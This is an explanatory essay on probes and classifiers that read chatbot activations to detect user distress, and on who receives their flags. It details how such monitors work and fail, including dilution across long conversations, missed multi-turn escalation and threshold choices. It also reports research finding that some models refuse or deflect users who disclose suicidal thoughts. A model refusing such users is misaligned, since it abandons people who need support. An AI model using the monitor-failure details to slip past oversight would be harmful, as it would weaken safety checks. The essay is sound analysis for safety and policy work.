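# Detecting distress inside AI models: help for users or surveillance

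## What a model-internal risk detector is and who can receive its signal

A risk detector is an automated system that scores a conversation for danger to the user or to other people. Companies that run AI chatbots rely on these systems because their staff cannot read every conversation. Many detectors analyze the words the user and the chatbot exchange, while a model-internal detector analyzes the numbers that the chatbot's own language model computes as it processes those words. Researchers have built model-internal detectors for hacking requests, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and signs of self-harm. A company can use the score to offer the user help, restrict the account or call the police.

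Suppose someone types, late in a long conversation, "I can't keep doing this. My brother ruined my life and he should find out how it feels." The message is despairing and angry but contains no plan. A detector scores it at 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The company has set its threshold for action at 0.7, and any score above that produces a flag.

The detector could send its flag back to the model writing the reply. The model might then ask whether the user is safe, and nobody else would learn of the score. This is still largely an idea for detectors that read a model's internals. In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post about blocking jailbreaks, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, lists feeding detector signals into how the model writes responses as a direction for future research.

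The signal could also go to the user, as a banner with a helpline number, or to someone the user has chosen. OpenAI announced in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that adults using ChatGPT would soon be able to name a trusted contact to be notified when the user may need support. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may already be notified, in rare cases, when OpenAI's system and human reviewers detect possible acute distress. Offering help in these ways, or adapting the model's reply, is care use of a flag, although company staff may see the signal before it reaches the family.

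Those reviewers are a third possible recipient. At OpenAI, trained staff read a flagged conversation in context and decide whether to dismiss it, ban the account or escalate the case. Using a flag to review, restrict or ban an account is moderation use. The last possible recipient is the police. OpenAI notifies them when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and it applies that standard flexibly because a user may never state the target, means and timing of an attack. A police referral is a company's own decision to report a user in this way, which is different from answering a legal demand for data.

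A single "danger" score does not separate the despair in the example, which calls for a helpline, from the anger, which on a bad reading might call for the police.

### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of steps called layers. At each layer, the model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, 2026) studies four small open models, the smallest of which has 28 layers and 1,024 numbers per token at each layer. The models that companies sell are far bigger.

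A probe is a small classifier that learns to detect one property of the text from these numbers. The simplest sort, the linear probe, computes

score = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function σ then converts w·x + b to a number between 0 and 1. With only three activations, say x = (2, −1, 0.5), weights w = (0.9, 0.4, 1.2) and b = −0.4, the sum is 1.8 − 0.4 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 1.6. The sigmoid converts 1.6 to 0.83, which is the score of the message about the brother.

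To train the weights, researchers run labelled examples through the model, collect the activations at one layer, and adjust w and b until examples of the property score high and the others score low. They also have to decide how to get one score from many tokens. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros use only the last token of each post. The baseline linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) averages over all tokens, which can dilute a single alarming sentence in a long conversation.

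Training another probe takes little work. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing*, a 2025 paper, reports 55 probes, one for each kind of harmful request, with ten example prompts per kind. The paper found high accuracy on held-out prompts, though the samples are too small to show much about rare errors. All 55 probes can read the same activations, so a company that already collects activations to catch hackers could add a probe for despair without changing the chatbot.

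### Text classifiers, and models that notice for themselves

A text classifier is a separate model that labels a conversation using only its text. It has to process the whole conversation again, whereas a probe reuses activations the chatbot has already computed. In Anthropic's jailbreak tests, a linear probe added almost no computation and performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the chatbot. The two also make somewhat different mistakes, so Anthropic combines them.

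Anthropic likens the activations a probe reads to the model's "gut intuitions", but the evidence that probes detect anything deeper than the text is mixed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested whether probes for harmful requests pick up more than the words of a prompt. The probes clearly did better than predictions based on the words alone on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts. Probes also have access only to the model's processing of what the user typed, so they have very little evidence of distress when a desperate user writes about something unrelated, such as cooking.

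A chatbot can also respond well to distress without a detector. Anthropic trains every Claude model to recognise expressions of distress and point people towards human support, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. This recognition affects only the reply and produces no separate score that could be sent to someone else. The training works imperfectly over long conversations. In simulated multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, Opus 5 responded appropriately from start to finish in 69% of cases without a system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model), and in 90% with the instructions used on Claude.ai. The tests are deliberately hard, but the results give a company a reason to want a second system monitoring conversations.

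However, a model that can detect a risk can easily be made to report it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic appends a brief instruction after each of Claude's replies, telling the model to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the user made a potentially harmful request and of what kind, and adds a priority score for human review. The purpose is to catch misuse, but the model that answers the user is also writing a note about the user for the company's staff.

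### How detectors go wrong

If 100 of 10,000 scanned conversations come from people in real distress, that 1% share is the base rate. The detector's sensitivity is the share of those 100 that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of the other 9,900 that it flags. The table gives invented figures for two settings of the same detector.

| | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
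| Distressed people flagged (sensitivity) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Distressed people missed | 10 | 30 |
| Others wrongly flagged (false positive rate) | 495 of 9,900 (5%) | 99 of 9,900 (1%) |
| Share of flags that are real (positive predictive value) | 90 of 585 (15%) | 70 of 169 (41%) |

The last row matters most to whoever receives the flag. At the lower threshold, the detector catches nine in ten distressed people, but most of the people it flags are not in distress because they greatly outnumber those who are. If only 10 of the 10,000 people were in distress, the positive predictive value at that threshold would fall below 2%, even with the same detector. Raising the threshold makes a smaller share of the flags false but misses more distressed people. The detector flags the message about the brother, which scored 0.83, only at the lower threshold.

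Research papers often report a different measure, the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros use it because it does not depend on any threshold, and their self-harm probes score between 0.70 and 0.97 depending on the model and the data. But a company deciding whom to flag needs a threshold, and a good AUC means only that a useful one may exist, not where it is. In *Linear Probes Transfer*, a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and on the independent set the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

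That figure is so far from the 0.05% of harmless queries that Anthropic says its combined system refused during a month of live traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it comes from testing single probes on prompts chosen to be confusing. The 0.05% comes from running a whole pipeline on ordinary use, most of which looks nothing like an attack. A novelist's suicide scene, or a widow's account of how her husband died, is much closer to the confusing prompts than to ordinary use. These are the hard cases for distress detection, and a detector could get many of them wrong while its average error rate over all traffic stayed low.

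How many false flags a company can tolerate depends on what happens after each one. In the two-stage design of *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a first detector that uses little compute screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. Anthropic points out that the first stage can tolerate more false positives because a flag there leads to a second check rather than a refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a deliberately cautious setting for hacking requests, which blocks roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than before, and acknowledges that it creates friction for harmless users. Those users can retry the prompt on a less capable model, whereas a police visit caused by a false flag can't be undone.

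### Distressing content, a distressed person, a person who will act

A flag on the message about the brother could mean that the text is about something distressing, that the person typing is in distress, or that the person is going to do something. Detectors mostly measure the first, but people who act on flags often want to know the second or third.

Some detectors are designed to flag writing about distress as well as distress in the writer. Anthropic runs a suicide and self-harm classifier on Claude.ai that flags possible suicidal thoughts and also "fictional scenarios centered on suicide or self-harm". When it flags something, a banner with sources of help appears. This breadth is reasonable for a banner, since a writer who doesn't need it can ignore it. Other detectors confuse the two by mistake. The harmless posts that Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros's probes wrongly flagged were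 mostly mental health advocacy, posts that opened with a content warning, and descriptions of somebody else's crisis. These posts used the vocabulary of an emergency although their writers were not in one. The probes also missed people, often those who wrote about self-harm in metaphors.

Identifying which distressed people will act is harder than identifying distress, and better probes alone will not solve the problem. A probe learns to predict the labels it is trained on. The labels in the Cardiff study classify social media posts by content. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*, which tested probes on mental health discussions among other material, used labels from another AI model, GPT-4o, and checked them against human judgement. The human annotators agreed with one another only 77.6% of the time. All of these labels describe text. To train a detector for people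 who will act, researchers would need to know what the writers did afterwards, which a collection of posts or transcripts does not contain.

The 0.83 score is therefore decent grounds for a gentler reply or an offer of help, which make sense even if the user is only upset, but it gives very little information about whether the brother is in danger.

### Which companies have disclosed probes

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all disclosed that they run probes on live traffic, with misuse as the stated target. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, report that their work informed the deployment of probes against cyberattack requests in public versions of Gemini. Anthropic stated in July 2026 that a probe on Claude Opus 5's activations screens all traffic for harmful cyber use and escalates what it flags to a separate language model. The same month, OpenAI introduced what it calls activation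 classifiers on two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. If the activations suggest that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the reply while another check determines whether to block it. OpenAI describes these safeguards for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical weapons.

None of these documents describes a probe for suicide, self-harm or violence against other people. Anthropic defines its self-harm classifier as a small AI model that scans the content of conversations. That description fits a text classifier, but Anthropic does not say whether the model uses activations. OpenAI lists "classifiers, reasoning models" and several other tools for finding potential violence, without saying what the classifiers take as input. A company may still be running a probe for distress that these documents do not mention.

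The known cases of distress detection are best treated as examples of text analysis. The older systems on social media and in schools scanned what people wrote, and Claude's crisis banner relies on a content-scanning classifier. There is no reason in the public record to assume that a probe was used for ChatGPT's alerts to parents and contacts, or for the police referrals that followed the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada.

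Whether a detector reads text or activations, the choices that affect the user come after the score. Someone has to set the threshold, decide who sees the flag and how long the company keeps it, and decide whether a signal gathered to help a user may also be used against them. A mistaken police visit is just as bad for the user with either kind of detector. Probes do make it cheaper to scan everyone, and they are already used outside distress detection. OpenAI uses activation classifiers as part of its monitoring for cyber and biological risk. Accounts that reach set risk thresholds in that monitoring may go to automated and sometimes manual review, and in more serious cases OpenAI suspends or bans them.

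## What researchers can read about a user's distress inside a model

The companies' disclosures about probes concern misuse, so the evidence on distress comes from research papers. Most of these papers study small open models, whose activations anyone can record. They show that activations carry information about self-harm and emotion, but they show less clearly whose emotion a probe detects and how long the model represents it. None of the probe studies checks its readings against the condition of the person who wrote the text.

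### A self-harm probe at every layer

Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, at Cardiff University, studied where in a model signs of self-harm can be detected. They ran social media posts through four models with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and recorded the activations of each post's last token at every layer. These models read from left to right, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole post. The researchers then trained a separate linear probe for each layer.

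The posts came from two collections. X-Sensitive contains English-language posts from X labeled for six kinds of sensitive content. The researchers drew 200 posts with the self-harm label and 200 with none of the six labels. They also drew a balanced sample of 600 posts from SH-Detection, a simpler collection whose posts are labeled by whether they show self-harm.

A linear probe can fit almost any training set when each post has up to 3,072 activations and there are only a few hundred posts, so the researchers judged the probes only on posts they hadn't been trained on. They split each collection into five parts, trained a probe on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test set. The table gives the average AUC at each model's best layer.

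| Model | Parameters | AUC on X-Sensitive | AUC on SH-Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 1 billion | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 3 billion | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Apart from the weak result for the smallest model, scores depended far more on the dataset than on the model. Every model scored at least 0.14 higher on SH-Detection than on X-Sensitive, while going from 1 to 4 billion parameters raised scores by at most 0.02. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros attribute the gap between datasets to figurative language in X-Sensitive and cleaner labels in SH-Detection. An AUC of 0.97 may therefore be due as much to clean test data as to the model's ability.

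The X-Sensitive controls are also unusually bland, because the researchers chose posts without profanity, drugs or conflict. A probe could get part of its score by detecting that a post is grim, whatever its subject. A detector on a chatbot would have to distinguish suicidal messages from messages that contain swearing or describe breakups or bad news.

In every case, the probes worked best at the last layer or the one before it, which the paper counts as 93 to 97% of the way through the network. Even at those layers, they missed distress expressed through metaphor and flagged accounts of other people's crises. They also missed self-harm posts that mentioned the law, the news or pop culture. A probe that made the same errors on a chatbot's users could miss someone who writes "I'm so tired of carrying all this" and flag someone who asks how to support a suicidal sister.

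### A direction that rotates

The researchers also used a simpler method to detect self-harm posts from a model's activations. They averaged the activations for the self-harm posts at one layer and subtracted the average for the controls. This gives a direction, and each post is scored by how far its activations extend along it.

The researchers compared the directions that represent self-harm in different layers using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Neighbouring layers had similar directions, with averages between 0.76 and 0.92. Between the first third of a network and the last third, the average fell to between 0.14 and 0.38, or roughly 82 to 68 degrees apart. The model represents self-harm differently in early and late layers, so a direction found in an early layer is of little use in a late one, and developers have to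 fit a detector to the layer where they plan to run it.

A single direction also captures less of the information about distress in some models than in others. The researchers measured this with Cohen's d, the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread within a group. On SH-Detection, d was between 2.03 and 2.08 for three of the models but only 1.18 for Gemma. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve, a d of 1.18 would correspond to an AUC of about 0.80, but Gemma's trained probe reached 0.97. Gemma probably spreads the information over many directions, which a trained probe can combine.

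### Emotion vectors in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic recorded activations in a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "desperate" and "calm", and had the model write 1,200 one-paragraph stories for each, in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the activations across each emotion's stories, starting from the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Then they subtracted the average across all emotions. Finally, they used emotionally neutral transcripts to find the main ways activations vary for other reasons, and removed those too. The result is a vector for each emotion, and the researchers can measure how strongly any new text activates it.

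The vectors respond to situations as well as to words. A message from someone who has been unemployed for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice activates the "desperate" vector, though the word never appears. In another test, a user says they feel great because a medicine has taken away all their pain, and the researchers changed only the dose. When the dose was dangerous, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, even though the user was not terrified. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the activation as the model's assessment of the situation, separate from the feeling the user expresses. That assessment may be more useful to a safety system than the user's mood, but a company would be wrong to record it as the user's mood.

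To find out whose emotion the vectors represent, the researchers had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with an emotion assigned independently to each speaker. They found two sets of vectors, nearly at right angles, one for the emotion of whoever is speaking at that point and one for the emotion of the other party. Neither set is specific to the user or to Claude. When the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2", they got much the same vectors.

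A detector for the user's feelings therefore has to track who is speaking. It should use the present-speaker vectors on the user's message and the other-speaker vectors on Claude's reply, though the latter also seem to contain some information about how the speaker might react. Small shifts in position matter too. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's feeling differs from the tone a good reply would take. Activations at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation with those at the colon just before Claude's reply (0.11, where 1 is a perfect match). The values at the colon correlated strongly (0.87) with the emotional tone of the reply, so a probe placed a few tokens too late would mostly measure how Claude is about to respond.

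In the previous section's message about the brother, "desperate" would probably be active in the first sentence and "angry" in the second, with something warmer just before the reply. This pattern is more informative than a single danger score of 0.83, but researchers still couldn't tell from it whether the user will do anything.

### Does the model know how its user feels?

The emotion vectors track the emotion relevant to the current passage and the words about to come, rather than anyone's lasting state. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting signal by creating dialogues in which a character has an emotion but hides it or talks about something unrelated. They trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions the character had. On held-out dialogues, it was right 76% of the time when the character hid the emotion and 39% when the character talked about a neutral topic, compared with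 about 7% for guessing.

The probe looked promising until the researchers ran it on a large collection of ordinary documents. The passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, and even they activated it only weakly. It had probably learned quirks of the invented dialogues. The researchers conclude that if Claude does represent a character's lasting emotional state, it either does so in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or stores the information with earlier tokens and retrieves it when needed.

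There is good evidence that models retrieve a person's emotion when the text mentions that person again. In texts about two people with different emotions, a later mention of one brought back the vector for that person's emotion and not the other's. Earlier context also affects how models represent later sentences. When a user wrote that their marriage had been "really hard" lately and then described an anniversary party, activations in the later layers still differed from those for a marriage that had been "really good", although the sentence about the party was identical.

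A model "knows" how its user feels only in a limited sense. Claude can infer a feeling from what the user writes, recall it later and use it in a reply. But no known signal inside the model keeps marking the user as desperate while they ask for a pasta recipe, so a detector has to catch distress where the user expresses it. A company that wanted to follow someone's mood across a whole conversation would have to choose to do that surveillance by keeping its own record of the readings.

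Sofroniew and colleagues built their vectors from stories the model wrote itself, and probes can be more accurate on artificial text than on text people write. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, trained probes to pick one of six emotions from the activations of several open models. When Llama-3.1-8B received only the bare text, the best probe was right 97% of the time on text written by a language model, but at most 57% of the time on tweets. When a prompt first told the model to identify the emotion, accuracy on tweets rose as high as 81%, but a longer wording of the same instruction lowered it to 58%.

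Maheswaran and Desarkar also found that a direction for an emotion extracted from one dataset could tell pairs of texts apart in another with little loss of accuracy. The emotion directions therefore seem real and fairly general. But how clearly a probe can read them depends on what the model has been asked to do, and chatbot users rarely begin by asking it to label their emotions.

### Looking for features without labels

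A probe can only find what its designers thought to label. Sparse autoencoders offer a way to search more openly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations x from a large dictionary of directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a learned direction, called a feature. Each f measures how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training penalises the network for using many features at once, so only a few are active for any given text. Researchers decide what a feature stands for by examining the texts that activate it most.

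*pSAE-chiatry* (2024), an early attempt to find psychiatric concepts inside a model, used a sparse autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, a small model. It found 29 features related to suicide and 42 related to sadness, but none for mania or paranoia. This is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that the model's abilities have critical gaps, because the autoencoder may have failed to isolate the missing features. Feature labels are also unreliable. *The Pain Axis* (2026) reports that features labelled "pain and suffering" in three models, including Gemma-2-2B, often encode something else.

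In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026) trained two versions of ALBERT, a compact language model, to recognise suicidal ideation. They trained the first on real Reddit posts and the second on 30% of that data plus posts that ChatGPT had written to cover neglected topics. They then used an autoencoder to turn ALBERT's 768 activations into 4,096 features. For each topic, they measured how much the average features of suicide-related posts differed in direction from those of unrelated Reddit posts, on a scale where 0 means the same direction.

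Inside the detector trained on real posts, the distance between suicidal posts and ordinary Reddit posts was 0.90 for unemployment and 0.18 for relationship problems, but only 0.024 for racism and 0.015 for immigration. A suicidal post about racism was therefore almost indistinguishable from an ordinary post inside that detector. In the version trained on posts written by ChatGPT, the distances for racism and immigration rose to 0.24 and 0.20.

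Part of that improvement may be an artefact, because the topic posts in the test were synthetic and the comparison posts were real. The second version could have improved by recognising ChatGPT's style. Ghanadian and colleagues also acknowledge that the distances do not establish what drives the detector's decisions, and they did not count how many people it missed on each topic. Still, the result gives a specific reason to suspect that a detector misses people in some groups more often than in others.

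### From decodable to clinically valid

Researchers call distress "linearly decodable" when a weighted sum of a model's activations predicts a distress label on new examples from the same dataset. To be clinically valid, a score would have to match the person's condition, as established by a diagnosis, a clinical interview or later events. The labels in these studies describe text, so predicting them accurately does not by itself show that a score is clinically valid.

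In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to label 1,504 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. The labels covered eight themes from a theory of suicide, such as loneliness and feeling like a burden. The researchers warn that the labels indicate themes in the posts and are not clinical assessments of risk. A probe that matched such labels perfectly would have learned to copy another classifier, including its mistakes.

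Synthetic data lets researchers test detectors without using real people's posts. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) introduced DeepSuiMind, a set of posts that language models generated to imply suicidal thoughts without stating them. Human annotators helped check the posts. Eight language models struggled with the test. Such tests are useful because suicide is rare and hints of it are hard to collect, and the Cardiff probes tended to miss those hints. But because no suicidal person wrote the posts, a good score would mean that a detector agrees with psychologists' theories about how suicidal people write.

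In psychology, a measure has concurrent validity if it agrees with an established measure taken at about the same time. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) judges that the concurrent validity of language models is partially supported, since they match purpose-trained classifiers on screening tasks for depression and anxiety. That evidence comes from the answers models give when researchers prompt or train them for the task, so it may not apply to a probe on their activations.

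A better design follows people over time. *Large Language Models Can Forecast Suicidal Ideation From Future Self-Narratives* recruited 164 adults, including a disproportionate number at risk of suicide, and interviewed them about their future selves. One language model wrote two continuations of each person's story, one with a possible suicide event and one without. A second model estimated how plausible each continuation was as text. The aim was to predict who would later have suicidal thoughts, even among people who had not disclosed any. The study is small, predicts thoughts rather than attempts, and uses a method that has little in common with a probe. But unlike the probe studies, it tests a text-based score against what participants later experienced. An equivalent test for chatbots would need volunteers who agreed to share their conversations and answer questions weeks or months afterwards.

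Probes may also not work equally well across languages and cultures. X-Sensitive is entirely in English. The survey describes a Portuguese model that detected suicidal ideation well, so detection is possible in other languages, at least with a model built for them. Goel and colleagues cite crisis simulations in which language models missed indirect or culturally embedded signs of risk. If a probe misses metaphors, it will miss more people in communities where suicide is hard to mention directly. None of these probe studies reports error rates by dialect or culture, and a single AUC for the whole dataset would not show differences between groups.

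### Text classifiers and real conversations

It is not yet clear that a probe detects distress better than a system that reads the text. The Cardiff researchers did not train a text classifier on the same posts, and the results for text classifiers come from different data and use different measures. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) reports an F1 score of 98.0% on explicit posts for a system that uses a small classifier for clear cases and passes harder ones to language models. F1 combines the share of real cases a detector catches with the share of its flags that are real, so this score can't be compared directly with an AUC of 0.97.

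*Beyond the Flag* (2026) compares how a commercial moderation tool, of the kind platforms already use, and language models rate real posts on a four-level scale of suicide risk. Its subtitle, "clinical framing closes the moderation gap", suggests that careful instructions to an ordinary language model can make up for much of what a general moderation tool lacks. A distress probe would have to compete with language models instructed in this way, and the probe's clearest advantage so far is that it costs almost nothing to run.

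Social media posts are also a poor substitute for chatbot conversations. People write posts for an audience, usually in one go, whereas a conversation develops over many turns and the chatbot's replies influence what the user writes next. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of safety tests for mental health chatbots, which rely mostly on small simulated test sets whose relationship to real usage is unknown. The study examined 20,000 real conversations instead. Four of its six authors work at the company Slingshot AI. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the health company Verily, have worked on detecting crises in text-based conversations. Both projects deal with text. Testing a probe on real conversations would also require the activations of the model that took part in them, and for the big commercial chatbots only the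 companies have both the conversations and the activations.

### What a correct reading changes

Goel and colleagues ran an experiment that approximates a chatbot receiving a correct warning from a detector that its user is suicidal. They tested eight models on three collections of posts, including both of the ones used in Cardiff. Each model answered the posts under four conditions, receiving the post alone, the post with a label, the post with a protocol that clinicians had helped to write, or the post with both. The protocol covered acknowledging distress, checking immediate safety and pointing to support. Another AI model, GPT-5-nano, checked the replies for 29 faults, such as ignoring the disclosure or giving inaccurate information.

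On the Reddit posts, adding the label alone made replies riskier in four of the eight models and significantly safer in none. Llama-3.1-8B refused or deflected on 1.2% of posts, down from 12.9%, but the share of its replies with at least one fault rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. On X-Sensitive, the label raised the share of Gemma-3-27B's replies with inaccurate information from 13.6% to 63.2%, with faults such as irrelevant sources of support and inappropriate advice to escalate. Passing a detector's flag alone to the model writing the reply could therefore make the reply worse.

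The researchers also looked inside six open models to see why some of them refuse people who disclose suicidal thoughts. They found a direction for refusal by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests, leaving out anything about suicide or self-harm. In the two models that refused most, the same direction predicted which disclosures they would refuse, with AUCs between 0.73 and 0.93. Removing it from the activations nearly eliminated explicit refusals, but the replies usually became riskier. Goel and colleagues caution that this does not prove the models mistake a disclosure for a harmful request. Still, the results give companies that run misuse probes a reason to check how those probes score messages from people in distress.

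The clinicians' protocol worked much better than the label. Without labels or a detector to flag anyone, it significantly reduced risky replies in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, and reduced refusals in the models that refused most. Adding the labels improved the results only slightly. The experiment used single posts and an AI judged the replies, so the benefit to real suicidal users is uncertain.

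## Google's probes for Gemini and the arithmetic of scanning everyone

The distress studies in the previous section mostly covered a few hundred or a few thousand posts, while a commercial chatbot handles many millions of conversations a week. Google's work on its Gemini models shows that a company can run a probe on all of these conversations at almost no cost, but at that scale even a small false positive rate can mean millions of false flags.

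### How the Gemini probes work

Kramár and colleagues tested their probes for detecting cyberattack requests on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each probe reads the activations from one layer near the middle of the model, and if its score passes the threshold, the system can intervene before Gemini replies. The paper covers only probes on the model's input and leaves probes on its replies for later work. The probes Google runs in public versions of Gemini may differ in detail.

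Monitoring every conversation with a second language model could double the cost of running a chatbot if the second model is as capable as the first. A probe adds much less because it reuses activations that Gemini has already computed. The best probes had error rates close to those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro used as monitors, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. At that ratio, a probe would add about 0.01% where a full-sized monitor would double the cost.

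The researchers set each probe's threshold by minimizing a weighted average of its errors. A false alarm on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, a missed harmful request 5, and a false alarm on a harmless question about cybersecurity 2. They reasoned that attacks are very rare, so the system should almost never bother ordinary users, but an occasional false alarm on a security question is acceptable. The probe they selected for further tests wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions.

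These weights reflect a judgement about which mistakes matter, and a distress detector would need different ones. For a distress detector, the widow describing how her husband died is the equivalent of the harmless security question. With Google's weights, a false flag on her message would hardly affect the choice of threshold. That might be acceptable if the flag only produced a helpline number.

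### One alarming sentence in a long conversation

A small example shows how badly averaging over all tokens can dilute an alarming sentence. Suppose a conversation has 1,000 tokens. Ten consecutive tokens score 4 before the sigmoid, and the rest score −3. The average is

(990 × −3 + 10 × 4) / 1,000 = −2.93,

which the sigmoid converts to 0.05.

Kramár and colleagues avoid this by sliding a ten-token window along the text, averaging the scores inside it, and keeping the highest average. In the example, the highest average is 4, which becomes 0.98. The probe they selected also learns which tokens in the window to weight most.

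But taking the highest score makes false alarms more likely in longer conversations, because they contain more windows and any one of them can set off an alarm. The researchers tested their probes on prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens and made up mostly of computer code. The table shows how some of the methods did.

| Method | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
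| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| A probe that adds up the highest single-token scores from 20 separate scorers | 0% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe missed only 13.7% of harmful short prompts, so testing it on short text would not have revealed its failure on long prompts. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but was 22 times as expensive.

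Few conversations about someone's life are as long as these prompts, so the exact figures would not carry over. Another result is more relevant to distressed users, because many people reveal despair gradually. Some of the test conversations began innocently and became harmful over several turns. The selected probe missed 26% of these, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.5%. By comparison, the probe missed 8.6% of short harmful requests. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not fully solve the problem of multi-turn conversations.

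### Sending only the uncertain cases to a larger model

Google's researchers also tested a cascade, a two-stage design like Anthropic's, with two thresholds. If a conversation's score is at or below the lower threshold, the system treats it as harmless. If the score reaches the upper one, the system flags it. A language model reads only the conversations that score in between and decides each case.

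If the thresholds were 0.2 and 0.95, for example, the message about the brother, which scored 0.83, would go to the language model. A recipe request that scored 0.01 would not, saving the company the cost of a second reading.

Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, sending Flash about 8% of cases. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty are wide. Another setting still did better than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost.

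The design saves money by relying on the probe alone when its score is very high or very low, so the language model never checks the conversations that score highest. This is reasonable if the only consequence is that Gemini declines a request. A company using a cascade to find people to report to the police would want to check the highest scores most carefully, which would reduce the savings.

### A probe for "high-stakes" conversations

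*Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* looks for a much vaguer property than a request for help with a cyberattack. It counts a conversation as high-stakes if it might lead to significant harm. Examples include medical questions, threats, and a worker's complaint about negligence on a building site.

The researchers trained their probes only on messages written by GPT-4o. They had it invent high- and low-stakes situations, then write messages for each in varied tones, lengths and languages. They removed ambiguous messages and those that a simple word-counting program could classify from giveaway words. Then they trained the probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, and tested them on other datasets, most of which contain text by real people.

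The probes had an average AUC above 0.91 on those datasets, performing about as well as monitors built from language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters while using around a million times less computation. Adding 32 labeled examples from the setting where a probe would run improved its performance, and with more examples the probes outperformed the best language model that worked from instructions alone.

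The results look worse at a low false positive rate. When the researchers allowed only 1% of low-stakes conversations to set off an alarm, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. They concluded that neither could work alone where false positives directly affect users. Single words could also cause the probe to make errors. It rated a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes until the researchers deleted "emergency".

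### Three ways to repurpose a probe

A company with a working probe can reuse it without rebuilding the chatbot, most simply by sending an existing score to someone new. The probe, the threshold and the number of flags stay the same, but a flag that used to show the user a helpline number now also opens a case for a reviewer. An engineer could make this change with a few lines of code, and the user would see no difference in the chat.

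Notes written to improve replies could be passed on in the same way. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of risk that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. They cover self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. A note that accurate is a reasonable basis for more careful replies, but it would be weak evidence against the user in a police report.

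A company can also change what a probe does by lowering its threshold. In Google's method, changing a single weight could do this. If a company decided after a publicized attack that missed cases matter ten times as much as before, the same calculation would generally produce a lower threshold. The probe would then flag people the company had previously decided to leave alone, even though their conversations were no different.

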